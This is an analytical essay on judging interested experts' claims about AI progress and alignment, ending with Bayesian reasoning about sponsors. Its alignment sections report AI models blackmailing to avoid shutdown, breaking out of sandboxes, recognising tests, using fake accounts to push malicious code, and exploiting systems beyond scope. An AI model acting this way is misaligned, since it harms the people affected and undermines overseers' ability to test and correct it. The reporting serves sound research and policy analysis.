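A better test of the optimists' case comes from Epoch AI, which gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Epoch is one small organization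 whose staff judged the work against their own expectations, so the result may not apply to other workplaces. But Epoch tracks AI progress for a living and had little to gain from an unimpressive result, which attracts less attention than a striking one.

The reported economic effects of AI are also modest. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, called the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026).

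The same models can produce these results and prove the Riemann hypothesis, partly because a benchmark needs answers that somebody can grade. Developers can train a model on millions of such problems and reward it for correct answers. Formal proofs are an extreme case, since a computer can check 17 million lines that no person will read. Much office work has no such check. Epoch's graders found that the models settled for their first attempts, had trouble identifying the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. That preference limits how much a model can improve by reviewing its own work.

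Whether an AI can do a job also depends on the pass mark. Fable 5.2's average of 82 percent would be excellent on many benchmarks, but an employer who needs every part of a report to be right would have to redo some of it each time. Errors also accumulate over a long job. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours with 80 percent success. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row and nobody corrects mistakes along the way, the chance of getting all five right is about 33 percent. The project may go well if a human checks each step, but the company would still have to pay for that person's time.

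Profits and economic statistics reflect how many people use AI and for what. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16 percent of American employees used AI daily. If AI made those people 10 percent more productive and changed nothing for anyone else, output per worker would rise by 1.6 percent, which could be hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes of economic growth. Weak profits are therefore poor evidence that AI lacks an ability, though high test scores are not good evidence that it can replace an employee either.

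### Who gains from which claim

AI companies raise money and win customers by claiming that their systems are or soon will be powerful, but they may prefer modest claims when a government is considering restrictions. Safety groups find it easier to raise money and be heard when progress looks fast. Academic skeptics may have careers invested in other methods, as Longuet-Higgins had in the study of the mind. Governments have used foreign programs to justify their own since 1983, when DARPA cited Japan's. Skeptics at the time doubted that the Japanese program was much of a threat. Most later Western assessments called it a failure, so the skeptics judged it better than DARPA did.

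There is little evidence on whether these interests change what AI researchers believe. The panel's median forecasts were much more cautious than the public predictions of company leaders. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Institutional incentives could explain this gap, but it could also arise because people who expect fast progress are more likely to found AI companies.

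The panel's ordinary members showed no such pattern. The Institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts in 408 pairings, and 32 differed significantly at the usual 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce about 20. This is evidence against the popular idea that industry staff are optimists and economists are doubters, but it is a weak test of employer bias because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, too few to reveal a moderate difference. The comparison also didn't test how the same people would answer if their employer could read the replies.

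Forecasting is a smaller case where outsiders can check the claims of interested parties. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In August 2026 he reversed this in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writing that AI agents were now close. He disclosed that he had been working with a company that makes such agents. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has the opposite interest. In February 2026 it objected, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, to a summary that described superforecasters as bullish about AI catching up with them.

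Scores from a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus show that de Neufville's denial was correct when he made it and out of date within about a year. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that in the summer of 2026 ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. His new interest in AI forecasting gives readers a reason to check his reversal, but the scores support it. Good Judgment can still point out that humans took the top four individual places in the latest contest.

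### Google DeepMind on its own speed

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI that helps to build its successors as a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

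The two statements could both be true. Suppose that writing code takes 30 percent of model development time and that AI makes this part ten times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so the whole process speeds up by a factor of about 1.4. If each improvement is also harder to find than the last, the extra speed may only keep the index rising at its old rate. AI would then be a major factor in the gains, but the trend would show no acceleration.

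Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to a change after the October report. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, and one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored nine points above Argon on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. But a company can release models more often without progressing faster, by dividing the same improvement among more of them.

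The company had reasons to want both messages. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support ways of slowing automated AI development. A laboratory that reports no speed-up has less to fear from such measures, while one whose AI improves itself looks like a good investment and employer. These incentives don't show that anyone misstated the facts, but they mean the October finding is not simply a statement against interest, as it would be if the company could gain only by exaggerating.

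Outsiders could test the claims if the company published its internal index for the months after October, which would show whether the trend had bent upward. A trial in which some teams worked without AI would show how much AI contributed, which the index cannot do. Until the company publishes such data, the October report deserves more weight because it gave figures, though only selected ones.

### Anthropic and the hacking model

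In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave the model to selected organizations to help them secure their software. The claim about the model's hacking ability is hard to judge, because Anthropic lost sales by holding the model back but gained a reputation for having built the most powerful one. Cautious buyers and officials may also think better of a company that shows restraint.

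In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw in a program from exploiting it, which means building a working attack. Epoch found a real jump in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the trend. At the earlier rate of progress, models would have reached this level around November 2026. Epoch could not tell how much Mythos had improved flaw-finding in practice.

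A model that is better only at exploiting flaws shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and the first attack, which hurts organizations that are slow to install patches. A model that is also better at finding flaws would uncover unknown ones, and could help defenders as much as attackers if defenders used it first. Anthropic's decision to give defenders early access makes sense in either case, but it would be much more valuable if the model is also better at discovery.

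Other evidence suggests that the jump was real. METR's estimate of about three hours for Mythos Preview, on general software tasks, was double the best figure from a few weeks earlier and close to the 3.4 hours that the panel's median expert had predicted for the end of 2026. Forecasters had also underestimated hacking ability the year before, when their Cybench predictions were 20 points too low, so the forecasting record gave experts little support for calling the claim implausible.

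Epoch had only public evidence, so it faced the same difficulty as outsiders judging the X-ray laser. A company that has found unrepaired flaws in widely used software has good reason to keep them secret, but those flaws are also the best proof of what its model can do. Unlike the laser's test data, this evidence can come out within months, because the company can publish a flaw once the software's owners have fixed it. Counting how many of the flaws were serious, and how many had gone unnoticed for years, would answer most of the question that Epoch left open. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The early release does not show that the April warning was exaggerated, since the safeguards may have removed much of the danger, but it meant that the company gave up only about two months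 of sales.

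## Claims about whether AI can be aligned

Whether an AI model is aligned is harder to measure than how many mathematics problems it solves or software flaws it exploits, because alignment depends on what the model will do when nobody is checking, in situations that may never have come up before. Some experts say they can prove that aligning very capable systems is impossible, and others expect ordinary engineering to be enough. Most of the dispute is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than people at almost every mental task.

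Experts who disagree about whether AI can be aligned often have different standards of success in mind. Those who call alignment unsolvable may mean that nobody can guarantee good behavior in every possible situation. Those who say it can be solved with the effort and time likely to be available may only mean that developers can make failures rare, or can get the next model to behave well enough to help align its successor.

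### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the strongest claim. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) concluded that the problem of controlling AI "is not solvable" and that people could hope only for safer AI, which he thought was not enough when human survival was at stake. In *Don't Build Gods*, a 2026 podcast from The Great Simplification, he discussed his estimate that AI has a more than 99 percent chance of causing human extinction and presented it as an impossibility claim rather than a calibrated forecast.

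The mathematics behind such claims goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost any question about what programs do. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied it to AI.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain the argument with an imaginary verifier that reads the code of any AI and always correctly reports whether it is aligned. Someone could write an AI that runs the verifier on its own code, then misbehaves if the result is "aligned" and behaves if it is "misaligned". Either result would be wrong, so the verifier cannot exist.

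Rice's theorem rules out a single method that can check the behavior of every possible program, but people can still prove things about a particular one. In 2009, researchers proved that the core of an operating system called seL4 does what its specification requires, although the theorem covers operating systems too. They succeeded partly because they had designed the program to make the proof possible. Melo and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with systems built from parts already proved safe. They also describe a filter that checks each output against a rule and replaces any that breaks it. The filter works if somebody can write a rule that separates good outputs from bad ones, but writing that rule is a large part of the alignment problem.

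Testing an ordinary neural network on every input is possible in principle but not in practice. The network takes an input of fixed length and always finishes its calculation, so the testing would eventually end. But if the input is only 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, the number of possible inputs has 302 digits.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Monitoring could catch the program misbehaving but could never establish that it is safe. Pérez-Acle states that his theorems are about worst cases and don't show that deployed AI agents fail. He also tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty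 of certifying safety comes from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. A cautious gatekeeper can refuse every program it cannot certify as safe, but it will then reject some harmless ones.

A more serious objection concerns AI systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system, but proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. Developers could allow only changes that come with a proof of safety, which Gumbau Mezquita counts as giving up some of the system's generality. The theorem doesn't establish how much they would have to give up or whether a restricted system could compete with an unrestricted one, and a government would need to know both.

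The result most relevant to current practice comes from *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which assumes that a model can tell when it is being tested and that testers see only its behavior. A model that behaves well only during tests would then give the same answers as an aligned model, so no finite set of tests could tell them apart. The result may not apply if testers can examine the model's internal workings or disguise their tests well enough.

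Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much safety is enough. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, agrees that developers can align systems for narrow tasks under restricted conditions. He calls alignment unsolvable because nobody can guarantee it across open-ended use, where rare failures add up. If a model fails once in 10 million tasks and handles a billion a day, it will fail 100 times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each failure does. Yampolskiy's claim that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where human survival is at stake is a judgment about acceptable risk and does not follow from any theorem.

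Yampolskiy also argued that nobody had proved the problem solvable. That was true, but engineers rarely have such a proof before they start. Yampolskiy quoted a good reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible design of a mind, including those nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky distinguished a proof of impossibility from the thought "I can't see any way to do that", and said he had only ever meant the latter.

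### Yudkowsky and Soares on getting it right the first time

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*).

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* bases its argument on how developers make AI. They don't write goals into a modern model. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and many different sets of goals could produce the same scores. The book argues that a capable enough system with the wrong goals would have reason to stop people from correcting it. Developers can study and fix a system only while it is too weak to overpower them, but their methods must still work once it is strong enough, when they might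 not get another chance after a failure. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 10*, defines the goal of alignment as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe.

This claim is about a particular family of designs, so it avoids the mistake Yudkowsky warned against, but it is hard to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that works on automating labor and have often been told that their work will destroy the world, called the argument unfalsifiable. They are right that good behavior by today's models cannot refute a claim about much stronger ones. The claim that today's methods will keep working is hard to test for the same reason.

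A Lawfare reviewer thought Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis was unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If each question independently had an 80 percent chance of going the way they expect, the chance of disaster would be about 51 percent. That would be an appalling risk, but much lower than the near certainty implied by the book's title.

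Some older worries about alignment have held up badly. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recalls that in 2019 leading researchers were debating whether anyone could get AI to understand human values. At the time, the most impressive systems learned by trial and error, like the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which played millions of games against itself. Developers then turned to models trained on huge amounts of human writing, and this training gave the models a good grasp of what people value. Like the British rocket experts of 1943, the pessimists had been judging a design that the builders did not use. Yudkowsky's side answers that a system can understand what people want without wanting the same things, just as a con artist can.

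### The case that alignment is going well

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope set out an early version of the optimistic case in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, and put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent. They argue that developers can read and change every number in a neural network and test it as often as they like, whereas parents and teachers cannot look inside a child's brain or rewrite it. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because developers can read billions of numbers without understanding them.

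Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has more evidence. In January 2026 he wrote *Alignment is not solved*, with a subtitle saying that it "increasingly looks solvable". Anthropic measures alignment mainly with automated audits, in which one AI puts the model under test into a situation that tempts it to misbehave, such as an imminent shutdown, and another AI grades its behavior. Claude models released in September and November 2025 did much better than those released in May. Earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down, but this kind of misbehavior fell to almost zero after some simple additions to the training data, and stayed there.

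Leike thinks developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and judge what today's models produce. Nobody yet knows how to supervise a system whose work people cannot follow. He plans to build an AI as good as people at alignment research, whose work people could still check, and let it work out how to align its successors. One reader objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Leike's plan needs an answer to this, since nobody could rely on the copies to catch one another's errors.

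Other researchers have also become more optimistic, according to Transformer. David Dalrymple, who runs a program at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. His view deserves more weight than the same claim from a developer selling a model, because he was giving up work in his own field.

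Garriga-Alonso mainly argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it. He expects improvement to stay gradual and no new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly on this point. If AI improves in small steps, each model will be a fair guide to the next, and developers can repair its faults in time. But the lessons from earlier models may not carry over if some step takes an AI from weaker than its overseers to stronger.

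Evan Hubinger, who tests Anthropic's alignment methods for weaknesses, falls between the two. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he first wrote for colleagues, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but expected trouble with systems smarter than people. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. According to Transformer, he said companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

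The table shows what each claim covers and what could count against it.

| Expert | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Nobody can fully control superintelligence | A superintelligence that people control, or a proof that one is possible |
| Melo and colleagues | No program can check every AI, but people can build some that are provably aligned | Failure to build a useful system this way would weaken the second part |
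| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence built with anything like current methods will kill everyone | A superintelligence built with those methods that does no such harm |
| Leike | People can align a human-level AI researcher, which can then do the rest | Such a researcher that hides its errors, or that cannot align its successors |
| Russell | Companies will not make AI safe enough without regulation | Companies that meet the reactor standard voluntarily |

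### What researchers as a group believe

Surveys of AI experts show more worry than certainty about alignment. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, 54 percent called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to survive and gain resources. The least worried were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments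 may make people worry, or worried people may read more about them.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment specialists for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, and most doubted that research was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrived. The survey came before the progress Leike describes, and people who expect alignment to be easy are less likely to make a career of it.

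### The tests of 2026

Anthropic's rating of the risk that misaligned actions by its models would lead to a catastrophe has risen slightly. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The company called it low in August 2026, and in November it gave the same rating to the risk from its new Claude Mythos 5.2.

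Anthropic tested how often its models used files or passwords from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 (an earlier model in the series) and 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

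Optimists can fairly point to how quickly the developers repaired the fault, and pessimists to its appearance in a new model only months after Leike had reported that a similar problem was almost gone. Leike's figure was not wrong, since it came from a different test, but a good score on one test evidently did not prevent the next model from failing another.

Suspicions of being in a test also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic conceded that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. At that rate, a test of 1,000 scenarios would include only about 40 in which it did not. If the model misbehaved in 3 percent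 of those, testers would expect about one example, too few to measure the rate reliably.

A model may suspect it is being tested without behaving differently. Leike reported that when Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious, the model became both less suspicious and less misaligned. That suggests suspicion was not hiding much misbehavior in Opus 4.5, but that model was weaker than newer ones. During one of the Institute's evaluations, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the Institute and Anthropic both found newer models better behaved but disagreed over whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested.

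Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, though its first search had missed one of the four. These incidents are only weak evidence of bad intentions, but a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do as much damage as one that means harm.

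Agents in an OpenAI system had less of an excuse when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Großmann quotes METR's investigation of the attack, in which one agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

### Who checks the developers

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic gave four reasons to think that severe hidden misalignment in its models was very unlikely: its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to go wrong, the particular training it had used, and the results of its alignment tests. Suppose that each reason alone would reduce an even chance of hidden misalignment to 30 percent. If the four were independent, together they would reduce it to about 3 percent. If all four depended on models behaving in tests as they do elsewhere, they could fail together, and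 the chance might stay close to 30 percent. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

METR, the evaluation group, reviewed this part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement that the risk was low therefore gives little support to the view that alignment is going well, because models that are safe only because their abilities are limited become less safe as they improve.

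METR has also criticized Anthropic's reasoning about a different risk, that AI could speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from models as of July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

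Outside reviewers see this evidence on the developer's terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but did not, and it made no redactions. It then gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team and had no veto over their analysis, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026). It kept the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same one. METR could at least tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing, which Roy Woodruff could not do about the X-ray laser.

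### Who gains from calling alignment hard or easy

Developers need alignment to look manageable, because few customers would buy, and few governments would permit, a product that its makers expected to escape their control. Anthropic has a particular reason to reassure people because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it has filed to sell shares to the public.

Critics have interests too. MIRI depends on donors who believe the problem is unsolved, and Yampolskiy has spent about 15 years arguing that advanced AI is uncontrollable. But MIRI first raised money to solve the problem itself, and in 2020 it announced that its main research effort had largely failed. Because it relies on donations, it had little to gain from admitting this. METR needs access that only developers can give, which might make it gentler on them, but its reputation depends on finding problems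 they missed.

Warnings can also serve a company. The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July 2026, asking for ways to slow automated AI development, had something to lose, though, since many AI workers own shares in their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

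David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit, for example by supporting requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. If safety rules cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04 percent of it on them, while a company with $500 million would spend 4 percent.

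A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress gives the charge some support. It would have let the government block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz, who usually favors strict rules, did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

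Amodei's November plan went further than the draft, and the waiting period would hurt the leading laboratories most, because rivals could use the time to catch up. Sacks also works for a president who opposes strict regulation of AI. Above all, Sacks's charge is about Amodei's motives, and alignment may be as hard as Amodei fears even if he wants rules that hurt his competitors.

An AI company benefits most from saying that AI is dangerous enough to need rules and that the company itself can handle it. So when a developer admits that alignment is unsolved, the admission is only partly against its own interest.

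### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023 OpenAI made one of the few promises in this dispute that came with a deadline. It said that Leike, who worked there at the time, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, would lead a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), they planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the remaining problems. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to that point.

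Leike and Sutskever both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received the computing power it was promised.

The deadline is July 2027, seven months away. OpenAI failed to keep its part of the promise long ago, when it dropped the team responsible for it. The technical forecast could still come true. In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote that aligning superintelligence was still unsolved but that the automated researcher was "in sight". If Anthropic builds one by next July, he will have been right about the intermediate step, but the plan also included solving the rest of the problem. If nobody does, his supporters can say that the team never got its resources, much as Caspar Weinberger blamed Congress for SDI.

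### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Reagan's critics and his generals argued past each other because the critics were judging a total shield and the generals a partial defense. The alignment debate has a similar problem. Proving that nobody can guarantee perfect alignment does little to rebut a developer who promises only that failures will be rare, and that developer does little to answer Yudkowsky by showing that the failure rate is falling. Optimists may also be judging the wrong design. Their confidence comes largely from models that learned from human writing, but developers increasingly rely on trial-and-error training, and Leike admits that in early 2025 he was nervous about its effects.

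AI developers run most of the tests on their models and decide what outsiders see, as the Army did with Patriot. But they can test far more often than a missile agency, which runs less than one intercept test a year. Millions of people also use AI models every day, so evidence for or against claims about current models appears quickly. This may not hold for superintelligence, because nobody can observe its failures before it exists.

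An AI model can also undermine a test itself, because it may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. In American missile tests, the dummy warhead can't react this way, and North Korea's decoys play no part. Designers of AI tests have to disguise them from the model, which becomes harder as the model improves.

The consequences of a mistake differ too. Listening to Hans Bethe about missile defense would save the government money if he was right, but leave the country without a shield it could have had if he was wrong. Companies are building more capable AI whether or not anyone can align it, so a government that only stopped funding alignment research because it believed alignment was infeasible would still face the danger, with less chance of a remedy. To avoid the danger, it would also have to stop the AI, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

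## How much weight to give an interested expert

Governments have to make decisions about missile shields and AI while most of the people who understand these technologies stand to gain or lose from those decisions. Ignoring these experts would discard most of the available knowledge, and averaging their opinions would give a sponsor's claim that a project will work the same weight as a sponsor's admission that it won't. Governments can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to account for both the statement and the speaker's stake.

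The rule works with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. An 80 percent chance is odds of 4 to 1. The odds after hearing the evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. When an expert calls a technology infeasible, the ratio is the chance that this expert would say so if the technology is infeasible, divided by the chance that they would say so if it is feasible.

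The table works through three illustrations with invented probabilities. Each starts from even odds that the technology is infeasible.

| Expert | Chance of saying "infeasible" if it is | Chance of saying so if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance it is infeasible, if the expert says so | Chance it is infeasible, if the expert does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% | 20% |
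| Committed opponent | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 61% | 11% |
| Sponsor | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 95% | 38% |

A committed opponent's claim that a technology is infeasible is still some evidence, because facts limit what even committed people will say. Critics of Reagan's missile shield could have said that no missile defense of any kind would work, but they accepted that one could protect silos. If an opponent would say "infeasible" whatever the facts, the ratio would be 1 and a listener would learn nothing from the claim. An opponent's concession is much stronger evidence than an objection, and in the table it lowers the chance of infeasibility from 50 percent to 11.

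Sponsors rarely call a workable project infeasible, so such an admission deserves a lot of weight. Roy Woodruff's doubts about Livermore's X-ray laser are an example. These admissions can still be wrong, as Wilbur Wright's 1901 remark about human flight was, if he meant it.

The conclusion also depends on the starting chance of failure. About a third of the physical military technologies that forecasters in the 1990s expected by 2020 had not arrived, so 35 percent is a defensible starting chance for an ordinary weapon. The figure should be higher for a weapon that an enemy will try to defeat. If the opponent calls a weapon infeasible, its chance of failure rises from 35 percent to only 46 percent, but if the sponsor does, it rises to 92 percent.

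### What a sponsor's silence tells us

If hearing a sponsor admit that a project is infeasible would raise a listener's estimate of that chance, not hearing an admission has to lower it. Overcoming Bias' *Calibrate Your Ad Response* states the general rule that people should expect new information, on average, to leave their estimates unchanged. The sponsor in the table admits infeasibility 21 percent of the time, which raises the chance that the project is infeasible from 50 to 95 percent. Otherwise the chance falls to 38 percent, so the weighted average is still 50. A sponsor's usual optimism is therefore weak evidence that the project will work.

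Silence about a particular test can be much more revealing. Suppose a program office publishes 90 percent of its successes and 30 percent of its failures. A failure is then seven times as likely as a success to go unpublished, so if the two were equally likely beforehand, an unpublished test has an 88 percent chance of having failed. But if secrecy rules keep back 80 percent of the successes and 95 percent of the failures, that chance is only 54 percent. Silence is therefore stronger evidence of failure when the sponsor was free to speak. Secrecy may explain why the Pentagon would not brief the Congressional Budget Office on Golden Dome, but it is a weaker excuse for the defenders who would not say where the office's estimate was wrong.

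People tend to overlook silence as evidence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which players with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the other players were not skeptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Governments buying a new kind of weapon usually wait years for any feedback.

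### Why advisers with a stake are still worth asking

The standard theory of advice from interested parties comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). They asked what an adviser can credibly report to a decision maker who wants something slightly different and cannot check the advice. Suppose the right budget for a project is somewhere between 0 and 100, with all amounts equally likely, and only the adviser knows it. The adviser always wants the government to spend 10 more than the right amount. If the government believed every figure, the adviser would inflate each one, and the government would soon stop believing the figures.

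An adviser who wants the government to spend 10 more than the right amount can still give credible advice if it is vague. Suppose the adviser says only that the right amount is "low" (0 to 30) or "high" (30 to 100), and the government spends the middle of that range, 15 or 65. An adviser who knows that the right amount is 25 would like 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so the adviser has no reason to lie. The cutoff is 30 because at that point the adviser wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If the adviser wanted only 5 too much, three categories would be credible. If the adviser wanted 25 too much, no advice would be credible, and the government might as well not ask.

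An interested expert's flat statement that something "cannot work" may honestly separate the hopeless projects from the rest without revealing whether the expert thinks the odds are one in five or one in a thousand. Pressing for an exact probability won't help much unless the expert also shows a calculation that others can check, as Carter did for laser satellites.

*The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) shows why a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one. Suppose a government is inclined to build a weapon, thinks there is a 15 percent chance that it is infeasible, and would cancel only if that chance rose above 50 percent. With the table's figures, a disinterested expert's warning would raise the chance to 41 percent, so the government would go ahead whatever the expert said and would gain nothing by asking. A warning from the sponsor would raise it to 78 percent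 and stop the project. But this sponsor would give no warning for 60 percent of infeasible projects.

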